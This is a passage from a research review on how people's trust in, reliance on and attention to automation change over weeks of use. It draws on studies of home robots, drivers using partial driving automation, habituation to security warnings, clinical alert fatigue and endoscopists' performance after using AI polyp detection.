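Trust and reliance can also depend on different things. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, varied how humanlike a task partner was and how long it took to act. Longer waits reduced both trust and reliance, but the partner's humanlike qualities affected only trust. If a robot's appearance matters less to people after a month, their trust scores might change while their reliance stays the same.

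A general trust score also combines tasks that people treat very differently. Participants in the Robot House said they would trust the robot to remind them to take medicine, but not to save someone they loved from danger. For the coffee robot, trust at the end of the study was strongly correlated with how useful people found it (0.77) and how much they liked it (0.54), so a high trust score may mainly mean that someone thought it made good coffee.

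If people use a robot less over time, they may pick up fewer errors from it even as their automation bias rises. Suppose a family asks a robot 20 questions a week, it gets one in ten wrong, and they believe 30 per cent of its wrong answers. They pick up about six errors in ten weeks. A year later, they believe 60 per cent of the wrong answers but ask only two questions a week, so they pick up about one error in ten weeks.

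People may also be reluctant to criticise a robot to its face. When the Care-O-bot itself asked participants whether it had made any errors, they said it had not, yet they rated the consequences of those errors as severe. Rossi and colleagues suspect that the robot's presence inhibited them. The coffee robot also asked customers to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10 before it finished serving them. If people become more or less polite to a robot as they get to know it, such scores could change even if their opinion of it does not.

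### Who stays to the end

Dropout affected some of these studies much more than others. Of the 53 people who signed up for the coffee robot, only 21 completed both surveys. Their attitudes were stable, but the other 32 may have felt differently. Some may have lost faith in the robot, and others may have liked it but ignored the final survey.

Dropout could also explain the later rise in evaluations of the home robots. If the users who liked the robot least stopped answering, the average would improve even if nobody came to like it more. Only three of the 63 people who began the Fetch experiment dropped out, too few to explain the fall in trust. At the Robot House, Koay and colleagues kept following only 12 of their 33 participants because they lacked the resources to follow them all.

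A group can seem to grow more careful because its most trusting members leave. It can also seem to grow more credulous if the people who catch a robot's errors give up on it, leaving those who notice the errors less or mind them less. Researchers can partly separate these cases by comparing how the people who left and the people who stayed behaved on the first day.

Some people also respond to a bad robot by no longer using it. A customer who dislikes the coffee robot can use a kettle instead, and will then adopt no more of the robot's errors. Studies of volunteers tend to miss people who distrust a robot but have to keep using it because their employer installed it.

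## Drivers and partial automation over weeks

Drivers who distrust partial driving automation can switch it off and steer for themselves. The system combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which steers. The driver has to keep watching the road and take over when the car cannot handle a situation. A driver who misses a hazard because the car gave no warning has made an omission error.

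Researchers cannot safely provoke omission errors on a public motorway, so they lend people cars fitted with cameras and record where drivers look, what they pick up and whether they hold the wheel. These recordings are evidence of complacency, not of omission errors.

### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. The longer drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

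Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, added two more groups, making 29 drivers in all. Group A's data are a later version of those in the first study, so only groups B and C are new evidence. The researchers measured visual-manual distraction, which includes using a phone or the car's screen, eating and grooming. They analysed video from motorways and similar roads at speeds above 25 mph. The table shows the share of driving time that drivers spent distracted:

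| Group and fortnight | Driving manually | With Pilot Assist | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 12.1% | 5.7% | −6.4 |
| A, second | 16.8% | 18.8% | +2.0 |
| B, first | 12.8% | 7.4% | −5.4 |
| B, second | 9.6% | 24.7% | +15.1 |
| C, first | 15.2% | 31.8% | +16.6 |
| C, second | 18.7% | 33.7% | +15.0 |

In the first fortnight, groups A and B were distracted for about half as much of the time with Pilot Assist as without it. In the second fortnight, both groups were more distracted with it than without it. A researcher who stopped after the first fortnight might have reported that the system made drivers more attentive. Throughout the study, group C was distracted for almost a third of its time with Pilot Assist.

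Reagan and colleagues tested these differences with odds ratios. The odds are the time spent distracted divided by the time not distracted, and the ratio compares them between two conditions, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The model allowed for the fact that each driver contributed many observations. The table gives its estimates with 95 per cent intervals:

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Group C |
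|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist against manual, first fortnight | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| Pilot Assist against manual, second fortnight | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |
| Pilot Assist, second fortnight against first | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
| Manual, second fortnight against first | 1.39 (1.04–1.85) | 0.87 (0.59–1.30) | 1.53 (1.26–1.86) |

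An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference, so the early advantage of Pilot Assist is uncertain for distraction as a whole. It is clearer for eating, grooming and similar tasks, where the ratio was 0.46 (0.23–0.92) in group A and 0.27 (0.18–0.42) in group B.

The later increase in distraction with Pilot Assist was statistically significant in group B but narrowly missed significance in group A. Group A was also more distracted when driving manually in the second fortnight, so Pilot Assist cannot explain all of that group's increase. There is stronger evidence that group A drivers took their hands off the wheel more. With Pilot Assist on, they had both hands off 0.5 per cent of the time in the first fortnight and 6.2 per cent in the second, an odds ratio of 9.55 (2.73–33.4).

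With Pilot Assist on, the share of time group A spent handling phones rose from 1.3 to 6.3 per cent. Group B almost never let go of the wheel and used electronics less, but the share of time it spent eating, grooming and doing similar tasks rose from 1.1 to 24 per cent. Counting only phone use would have made group B look more careful than before.

### How much driving the Volvo figures rest on

Group A's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of 1.6 hours in the first fortnight's footage and 1.0 hour in the second. Group B used it for 2.4 hours and then 0.6 hours. Group B's figure of 24.7 per cent of that time distracted in the second fortnight therefore represents about nine minutes, in roughly 25 episodes averaging 20 seconds each, so a few long episodes could have changed the result. Because group B used the system much less in the second fortnight, its total time distracted with Pilot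 Assist on actually fell slightly, from about eleven minutes to nine.

Some drivers may have tried the system cautiously and then stopped using it, and Reagan and colleagues think this made the differences larger. If cautious drivers stopped and relaxed ones continued, average distraction with Pilot Assist could rise even if no individual driver became more distracted. Dropout can distort studies of home robots in a similar way.

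Group C differed from the others in several ways. The researchers chose its nine members because they drove at least 100 miles a week on highways. Training for groups A and B had emphasised the system's limits, but group C heard more about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Volvo dealers had also updated the software twice by then. The first update let the automated steering stay on in more places, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more noticeable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan says the team could not be sure that the software explained the differences between groups.

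The amount of use may explain some of the differences between the groups. Group C averaged two hours of Pilot Assist per driver in the first fortnight, whereas group A averaged about 16 minutes per driver in the whole month. At a steady pace, group C's drivers would have passed 16 minutes within two days. They may have gone through the same change as groups A and B so early that a fortnight's average hides it. In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that more driving on roads where the system works well may have led to the faster increase in distraction. Results broken down by hours of use, rather than by fortnight, would help test this.

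A participant in a one-hour experiment can spend longer with a system than group A's drivers did in a month of analysed footage. The drivers' total use was higher, because the researchers left out dark or unclear video and other kinds of road. A long single session should capture the change in group A if only minutes of use matter, but drivers may also need time to get used to the car, the cameras and the commute, which an hour in a laboratory cannot provide.

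### Learning to silence the reminders

Many cars with partial automation try to detect when drivers stop paying attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024; journal version 2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues observed how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these safeguards during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The participants drove a total of 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on.

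Autopilot at that time used a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel to estimate whether the driver was paying attention. If the sensor detected too little force, the car's central screen showed a small icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car sounded a tone. Eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

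Drivers received 3,858 alerts, of which 98 per cent ended at the silent first stage. The researchers estimated how the rates changed:

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage reminders rose by 26 per cent (95 per cent interval 15 to 38), and escalations fell by 64 per cent (23 to 83). Most of the rise in reminders came between the second and third weeks, later than a power-law learning curve would predict.

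Drivers can keep alerts from escalating by nudging the wheel, whatever they are looking at, so a manufacturer that counted only escalations might wrongly conclude that its drivers had become more attentive. For example, a driver who reads messages for 40 seconds without touching the wheel may set off the louder alerts. If they split the 40 seconds into four equal periods and nudge the wheel between them, they may never hear a tone.

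Drivers' behavior around the reminders suggests that many had learned to do something like this. Mueller and colleagues coded video from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share they spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving. After an alert ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner.

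When reminded that their hands were off the wheel, drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first and fourth weeks, so they had not simply habituated to the reminders. They had also learned how little the car required of them. The IIHS president, David Harkey, says drivers can learn from such a system that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

The fall in escalations may still have made driving safer, since IIHS cites research that longer lapses of attention carry a greater crash risk. But IIHS also points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. The reminders themselves drew drivers' eyes from the road to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before a first-stage reminder but only 56 per cent of the time during it.

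Some early escalations probably had little to do with inattention. Drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before 31 of the 46 escalated alerts where the video was clear enough to tell. A resting hand might not apply enough turning force, and someone new to the system might not know what else the car required. Once drivers learned to nudge the wheel, escalations would fall even if their attention stayed the same.

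The study also could not measure attention over whole trips, because the researchers coded behaviour only near the alerts. The situations they coded may have differed between weeks, since drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of the alert sequences in the first week and 43 per cent in the fourth. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall mostly reflects a change in that driver's behaviour.

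The Model 3 had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor attention during the study. A system that tracked drivers' eyes would make it harder for them to read a phone between nudges, though they might still learn how long they could look away before it responded.

### A weekly day without automation

Drivers choose when to switch automation on, which makes it hard to tell how the system affects them. If they use it mainly on quiet roads, where they would be more likely to text anyway, they will text more with it on than with it off, even if it has no effect on texting.

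Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) found a way to reduce this problem in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Level 2 is the engineering standard's name for partial automation). They lent 30 commuters who had never used partial automation one of five Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac models for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, they barred the drivers from using the automation. They compared motorway driving on that day with motorway driving on another day in similar weather, when drivers could use automation as they liked.

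The result depended on which manual driving was used as the baseline. On days when automation was allowed, drivers texted more, did more secondary tasks overall and showed more signs of fatigue with it on than with it off. Only listening to the radio was significantly more common with automation than on days when they had to drive manually. Drivers used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, which probably explains much of the difference between the two comparisons.

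Cooper and colleagues conclude that secondary tasks "did not alarmingly change" with automation. Their study supports this for the drivers' average behaviour on commutes, but finding no significant difference does not rule out a modest effect.

The Volvo study had no days when drivers had to drive without automation, so its comparisons with manual driving could make Pilot Assist look more distracting than it was. However, this does not easily explain why groups A and B were less distracted with the system at first and more distracted later. It could explain that change only if these drivers also changed when they used the system, perhaps by saving it for quieter roads once they knew it better.

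Over the weeks, the Utah drivers became more likely to use their phones and do other tasks that needed their eyes and hands. The increase did not differ significantly between driving with and without automation. (The paper gives a p-value of .031 for the test of all secondary tasks together, but the F statistic beside it corresponds to about .31, and the researchers treat the result as non-significant.) Texting was especially rare in the first week and much more common afterwards, so the low first week may account for most of its rise.

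Perhaps the drivers were more careful at first because they were in an unfamiliar car with a camera pointed at them, and then relaxed. If so, a short study would understate distraction even if automation had no effect on it. But the drivers' behaviour on days without automation can't rule out such an effect, because drivers who get used to answering messages while the car steers may keep doing so when they have to steer themselves. To test this, researchers would need to lend the same cars to a second group with the automation disabled for the whole period.

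Among drivers who received any warnings from the car to hold the wheel or watch the road, the warnings also became more frequent. Some drivers got several a minute and treated them as a nuisance they could silence with a light touch on the wheel or a glance at the road. This fits the pattern among the Tesla drivers, although the Utah researchers could not establish why the warnings increased.

Drivers' use of the automation did not change detectably. They had it on for more than 70 per cent of their motorway time throughout, and they switched it back on just as quickly after turning it off. The researchers had encouraged them to use it whenever they felt comfortable, so this share may be higher than among ordinary owners. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar result from Stapel and colleagues, whose drivers used partial automation for 57 to 63 per cent of their motorway driving over 12 weeks.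 Usage records alone would have shown steady reliance, but the warnings and phone use suggest that drivers were supervising the system less closely.

### The same test before and after

The Utah drivers also took a more controlled test before and after their weeks of commuting. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle* *Automation*, had them drive two motorways, each with and without automation. One was straight and busy, and the other wound through mountains. Every three to five seconds, a device on the driver's arm vibrated and the driver pressed a button against the steering wheel. People usually respond more slowly when driving demands more of their attention. These were the average response times:

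| Road and test | Manual | With automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, before | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| Straight road, after | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| Winding road, before | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| Winding road, after | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

Drivers responded more slowly with automation on than with it off, which Strayer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the drivers were paying more attention to the road. After six to eight weeks, the difference had shrunk by more than half on the straight road but had hardly changed on the winding one. If this interpretation is right, results from a first session would overstate how closely drivers later watch an easy road, but would predict fairly well how they supervise the car on a demanding one.

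The test cannot show what the drivers were attending to, because a bored or drowsy person also responds slowly, and someone puzzling over the car's controls might too. The researchers also recorded brain activity to measure workload and visual engagement, and found no significant difference between driving with and without automation or between the two tests. They used a statistical model in which automation slowed everyone by the same amount, which may make the changes in response time look more certain than they are.

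A researcher sat in the car during both tests. Few people would pick up a phone in that situation, and the researchers acknowledge that drivers might behave differently alone. In the first test, as in many single-session experiments, drivers used a new system under close supervision. By the second, they were familiar with the system but just as closely supervised, so the study could detect only changes in behavior that appeared even while drivers were being watched.

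### Trust on the road

During the weeks of commuting, the Utah drivers answered the same questions four times. Among the 20 who completed every survey, average trust in the automated systems rose from 3.25 to 3.45, 3.50 and then 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. The rise showed no sign of levelling off. The drivers reported no change in how often the systems surprised them by malfunctioning. Strayer and colleagues also cite surveys of experienced users in which trust increased with experience.

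By the end, drivers agreed more strongly that they did things unrelated to driving while the automation was on (up from 2.60 to 3.25), and they were less uncomfortable about using it without monitoring it closely. Yet they also agreed slightly more that they were "totally focused on the road" (up from 3.90 to 4.10). They may have been choosing safer moments for other activities or overestimating how well they could do two things at once, but the surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

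Drivers' trust before the first drive was a poor predictor of their later ratings. The researchers compared two early measures, trust in automated driving and trust in technology generally, with 11 later ratings of the systems, the experience of driving with them and the driver's own attention. Only one of the 11 was significantly related to either early measure. With about 29 people, a correlation had to be around 0.37 to be significant, so weaker relationships could exist. Still, a questionnaire on the first day would not have reliably identified the drivers who later said their minds wandered.

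### Longer use and missed failures

Two months is short compared with the years that people keep a car. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) used data from two earlier studies. One observed owners in their own cars for a year and the other observed people who had borrowed a car for a month, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which published the research.

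Dunn and colleagues proposed from these data that drivers pass through phases. In Cooper and colleagues' description, drivers are wary of diverting their attention while they learn what the system can do, and become more willing to take up other tasks once they are familiar with it. But people who choose to buy a car with partial automation may differ from people who agree to borrow one, so a difference between the two groups may not be due to longer use. Cooper and colleagues point out that no single study had demonstrated the phases. They regard the increase in warnings among the drivers in their own study as consistent with the later phase, in which people test the system's limits.

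None of these measures shows how many more failures an experienced driver would miss than a newcomer. The *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, by the US road safety agency NHTSA, recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. It found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and how much of the automation was active. With only 71 events, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in risk. A driver can also look away many times on an empty road without having a near-crash, so these counts can miss inattention.

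Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues that tested the connection more directly. Drivers using partial automation took up other tasks and then did not recover when the system unexpectedly failed, although the researchers had told them to stay alert for failures. The experiment shows how distraction can lead to an omission error, but not whether such errors become more common with practice.

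To test how length of use affects drivers' responses to a failure, researchers could randomly assign new users to either one day or two months with the same car, then give everyone the same unexpected failure on a closed track. Each group would also need some drivers who faced the hazard without automation. The closed track would keep people safe, but it might also put drivers on guard, as in the first week with a camera.

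## Warnings and alarms that people stop heeding

Drivers in the Tesla study kept responding to reminders to hold the wheel because ignoring them had consequences. People can dismiss many other warnings with one click, usually without anything bad happening. People who see such a warning every day tend to respond to it less, so repeated exposure here reduces reliance on automation. They may have stopped noticing the warning, have too many warnings to deal with, or have learned that it is usually false.

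### How to tell habituation from tiredness

Suppose a printer beeps every few minutes in a quiet office, and a researcher counts how often a worker looks up. If the worker looks up less and less, that suggests habituation, but a tired worker would do the same. The researcher can silence the printer for an hour and see whether the worker responds to the next beep. Psychologists call this return of the response spontaneous recovery. But an hour's rest would revive a tired worker too, so the researcher also plays a different sound. If the worker looks up at that sound but still ignores the beep, tiredness can't be the explanation. The new sound may also make the worker respond to the old beep again, an effect called dishabituation.

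Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, follow Rankin and colleagues in listing characteristics of habituation, including these three. The response to a stimulus falls faster when the stimulus comes more often. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the response falls faster or further than it did at first. Some of the loss can last for weeks. A warning that appears every working day could therefore lose its effect over a month, even if people's response to it recovers a little each night.

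### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, point out that earlier studies of habituation to computer security warnings observed people in a single session, and that many inferred habituation without measuring it. They scanned the brains of 15 people for about half an hour at the same time each day for five consecutive days. Participants saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day, for three seconds each time, and rated how serious each one was. Half of the warnings looked the same every time. The others changed between showings, with an added symbol, a red background, a wobble or a zoom.

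Activity in brain areas that process vision fell as a warning was repeated within a day, and activity in another area, the insula, fell over the week. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) describe this kind of decline as neural habituation in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. Eye tracking also showed that the average number of fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one point, fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth.

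The estimates by Vance and colleagues imply that participants made about 0.75 fewer eye fixations on a warning the fourth time they saw it than the first time that day. By the next day, the number of fixations had risen by 0.37, about half of the drop. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in eye fixations by about a third within a day and about a fifth across the week. The researchers had also expected attention to recover more overnight for these warnings than for unchanging ones, but found no difference.

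These results meet most of the tests for habituation. The response fell, partly recovered after a rest, and fell more slowly when the stimulus changed. The researchers also mixed in new pictures of ordinary software each day to separate the effect of repetition from general fatigue. They did not test dishabituation.

People who look less at a warning may still recognise it at a glance and do the right thing. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (2021), a review, mentions a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Much of that fall could be because nobody needs to read the same message three times. The scanner experiment also showed people 160 warnings in half an hour, far more than they would see at a desk.

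### Three weeks of risky apps

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that recorded what people did. They asked students to install and rank three apps from an online store every weekday for three weeks, using their own phones. The researchers ran the store but told the students that they had no connection with it.

Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned that they could lose their course credit if they recommended too many dangerous apps. The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of about five warnings a day, and over a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

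| Appearance of the warnings | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Students usually heeded these warnings on the first day, but three weeks later, those whose warnings never changed were installing almost half of the apps they had agreed to reject. A study that ended after the first day would have missed this decline.

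The odds that students heeded a warning and rejected a risky app were also about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day. The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the evidence for the decline. The recovery was significant in the paper's one-sided test, but the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the decline. No student was harmed by installing a risky app, so students may have learned that ignoring the warnings had no consequences. The researchers reply that this was equally true of both groups. That is a good answer for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, because a red background does not make an app more dangerous. But it does not explain why the group with changing warnings also became less careful. Those students may have habituated more slowly, learned that nothing bad happened,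 or got tired of looking for a replacement each time they rejected an app.

*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), an earlier report on the scanner experiment by the same research group, concludes that single-session studies are valid proxies for longitudinal ones. This is plausible for sessions that repeat a warning many times, since attention fell sharply by the second showing and kept falling through the week. The conclusion does not apply to an experiment that sounds an alarm once. The 2018 paper is more cautious, noting that people may habituate differently to the same number of warnings when they all come within an hour.

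### Doctors and their alerts

Hospitals and clinics have a similar problem, which researchers call alert fatigue or alarm fatigue, though they don't agree on what the term means. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review intended to provide a common definition, found that many publications gave only loose descriptions or none. These descriptions combine too many alarms, frequent false alarms and staff becoming desensitised.

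Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may receive more information than they have time to sort (cognitive overload), or each exposure to an alert may weaken their response to it (desensitisation, or habituation). The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software reminded them, for example, that a patient was due a flu vaccine, and warned them about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

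Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and the acceptance rate was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder. The rate was also 10 per cent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference, so clinicians were not ignoring reminders simply because they were busy.

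Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking 46 clinicians' monthly responses to six newly introduced reminders. Only responses to a flu vaccine reminder peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers conclude that the records give no evidence of desensitisation.

That conclusion may be too strong. Monthly figures can hide a fall within the first few showings, as happened in the scanner. The clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so a new reminder may never have seemed new to them. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. According to the paper, this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Ancker and colleagues accept that the number of alerts may have left little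 room for further desensitisation.

The evidence for overload also has a weakness, because it mostly compares different clinicians. If a dismissed reminder reappears at the patient's next visit, clinicians who dismiss more reminders will also see more repeats. The repeats would then result from low acceptance rates as well as possibly causing them.

Another study did find a decline over time. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, examined alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, 178 doctors received 907 alerts over 36 weeks. They responded to about half at first and to between 30 and 40 per cent at the end, with the rate falling by 2.7 per cent every two weeks. (Ancker and colleagues give the same fall per week,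 but that would leave a final rate of about 19 per cent.)

On average, each doctor received only about five of these alerts, or one every seven weeks. Strict habituation is a poor explanation for the decline in response, because the response should have had time to recover between alerts. The doctors may have been reacting to all the other alerts they received, or decided that the trial did not suit their patients.

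More recent work has not settled which explanation is right. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) treats alert fatigue as a single construct, in which many alerts push clinicians from careful thought towards mental shortcuts. It attributes this model to Ancker and colleagues, although their 2017 study tested two competing explanations and found support for only one. The review also describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. But that study compared different groups of nurses and relied partly on self-reports.

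### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

People may also stop responding to an alarm because it is usually false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This can happen without any loss of attention, because people are learning how reliable the alarm is. A nurse can hear an alarm and decide that a loose sensor probably set it off.

Whether this decision is sensible depends on the costs. If p is the chance that an alarm is true, H the harm that a response to a true alarm prevents, and C the cost of responding, it pays to respond when

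p × H > C

Suppose checking an alarm takes two minutes and catching a real fault saves an hour of repairs. Checking then saves time on average if more than one alarm in 30 is true. If only one in 50 is true, a technician saves time overall by ignoring the alarms, even though they will miss some faults.

People don't necessarily follow this rule. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians' response rates may reflect probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as it is true. If one alarm in five is true, a technician who matches probabilities has perfectly calibrated trust in the alarm but checks only about one in five. A technician who can't tell which alarms are true will then miss about 80 per cent of the real faults, although by the rule above they should check every alarm.

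At work, a reasonable decision to override an alert can look like habituation. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied alerts about painkillers that might not suit a patient's genes. Clinicians became more likely to override an alert with each additional one, and more likely to accept it after a long gap between prescriptions, with a cut-off at 409 days. This resembles habituation, in which a response fades with repetition and recovers after a rest. However, many of the patients had already taken the drug without trouble, which is a good reason to override the alert, and that reason may weaken when the last prescription was more than a year ago.

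Ancker's repeated reminders raise the same difficulty. When clinicians overrode the first reminder about a patient, they overrode later ones 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.9 per cent when they had accepted the first. A clinician who has already decided that a patient does not need a test has no reason to reconsider when the same reminder reappears. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, possibly because they had less training in pharmacology and learned more from the alerts.

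*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) reports that 76 per cent of surveyed doctors found alerts helpful, but 55 per cent admitted dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, so the removed alerts had probably had little influence on it. The result does not show whether doctors paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

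Timing also affects whether people heed an alert. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, doctors said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. A doctor could do this on the first day, before becoming habituated to the alerts.

An experiment could test whether people ignore an alarm because of habituation, false alarms or overload by changing one thing at a time. If a new colour or sound restores the response while the share of false alarms stays the same, people had probably habituated to the alarm. If the response returns only after people see that the alarm has become more accurate, they had been ignoring it because of its false alarms. If the response returns when other alerts are removed, they were probably overloaded.

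### Fewer false alarms obeyed, more true alarms missed

An invented example shows how many true alarms people may miss as they stop obeying false ones. A machine sounds 100 alarms, of which 10 are true, and its users can't tell which:

| Share of alarms heeded | False alarms acted on | True alarms missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (newcomer) | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 |
| 30% (after months of use) | 27 of 90 | 7 of 10 |

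Commission errors fall by two-thirds, but missed true alarms rise from one to seven. A researcher who counted only commission errors would conclude that automation bias had decreased. Experienced users can avoid this trade-off only if they learn which alarms to take seriously, for instance because false ones tend to come from one faulty sensor.

Recent reviews suggest that hospital staff miss or disregard important alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched alarms off. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts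 out of habit and so overlook true ones.

People who ignore alerts can still make omission errors. A doctor who dismisses every drug alert may still assume that a prescription is safe when no alert appears. Such errors would not appear in Ancker and colleagues' records, which cover only alerts that the software gave.

The clinicians accepted fewer than one drug alert in 100, so they could rarely have made a commission error by following a false one. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, incorrect support led to many more errors. The tasks and alerts differed, but the contrast suggests that someone who used an experiment with attentive participants to predict behaviour in a busy clinic could be badly wrong.

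A single session overstates obedience mainly when the alarm is new to participants, because people bring their existing habits to familiar warnings. Vance and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Krol and colleagues in which 81 per cent of participants ignored a download warning, and 56 per cent of those who ignored it blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. However, Dissegna and colleagues found that habituation can be tied to the setting in which it developed, so testing people in a laboratory may partly restore a response they had lost.

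If the robot in the Georgia Tech mock fire had led the same people out of the building for a false alarm every month, fewer of them would probably have followed it by the end of the year.

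## AI advice and AI agents in daily work

AI that marks the image a doctor is looking at is harder to ignore than a drug alert, which the doctor can dismiss. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel through a camera on a flexible tube, and detection software can mark anything on the screen that might be a polyp. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

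### Three months of AI in four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined how endoscopists who regularly used AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021, which then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures with the software in place. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

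| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Fortune (2025).

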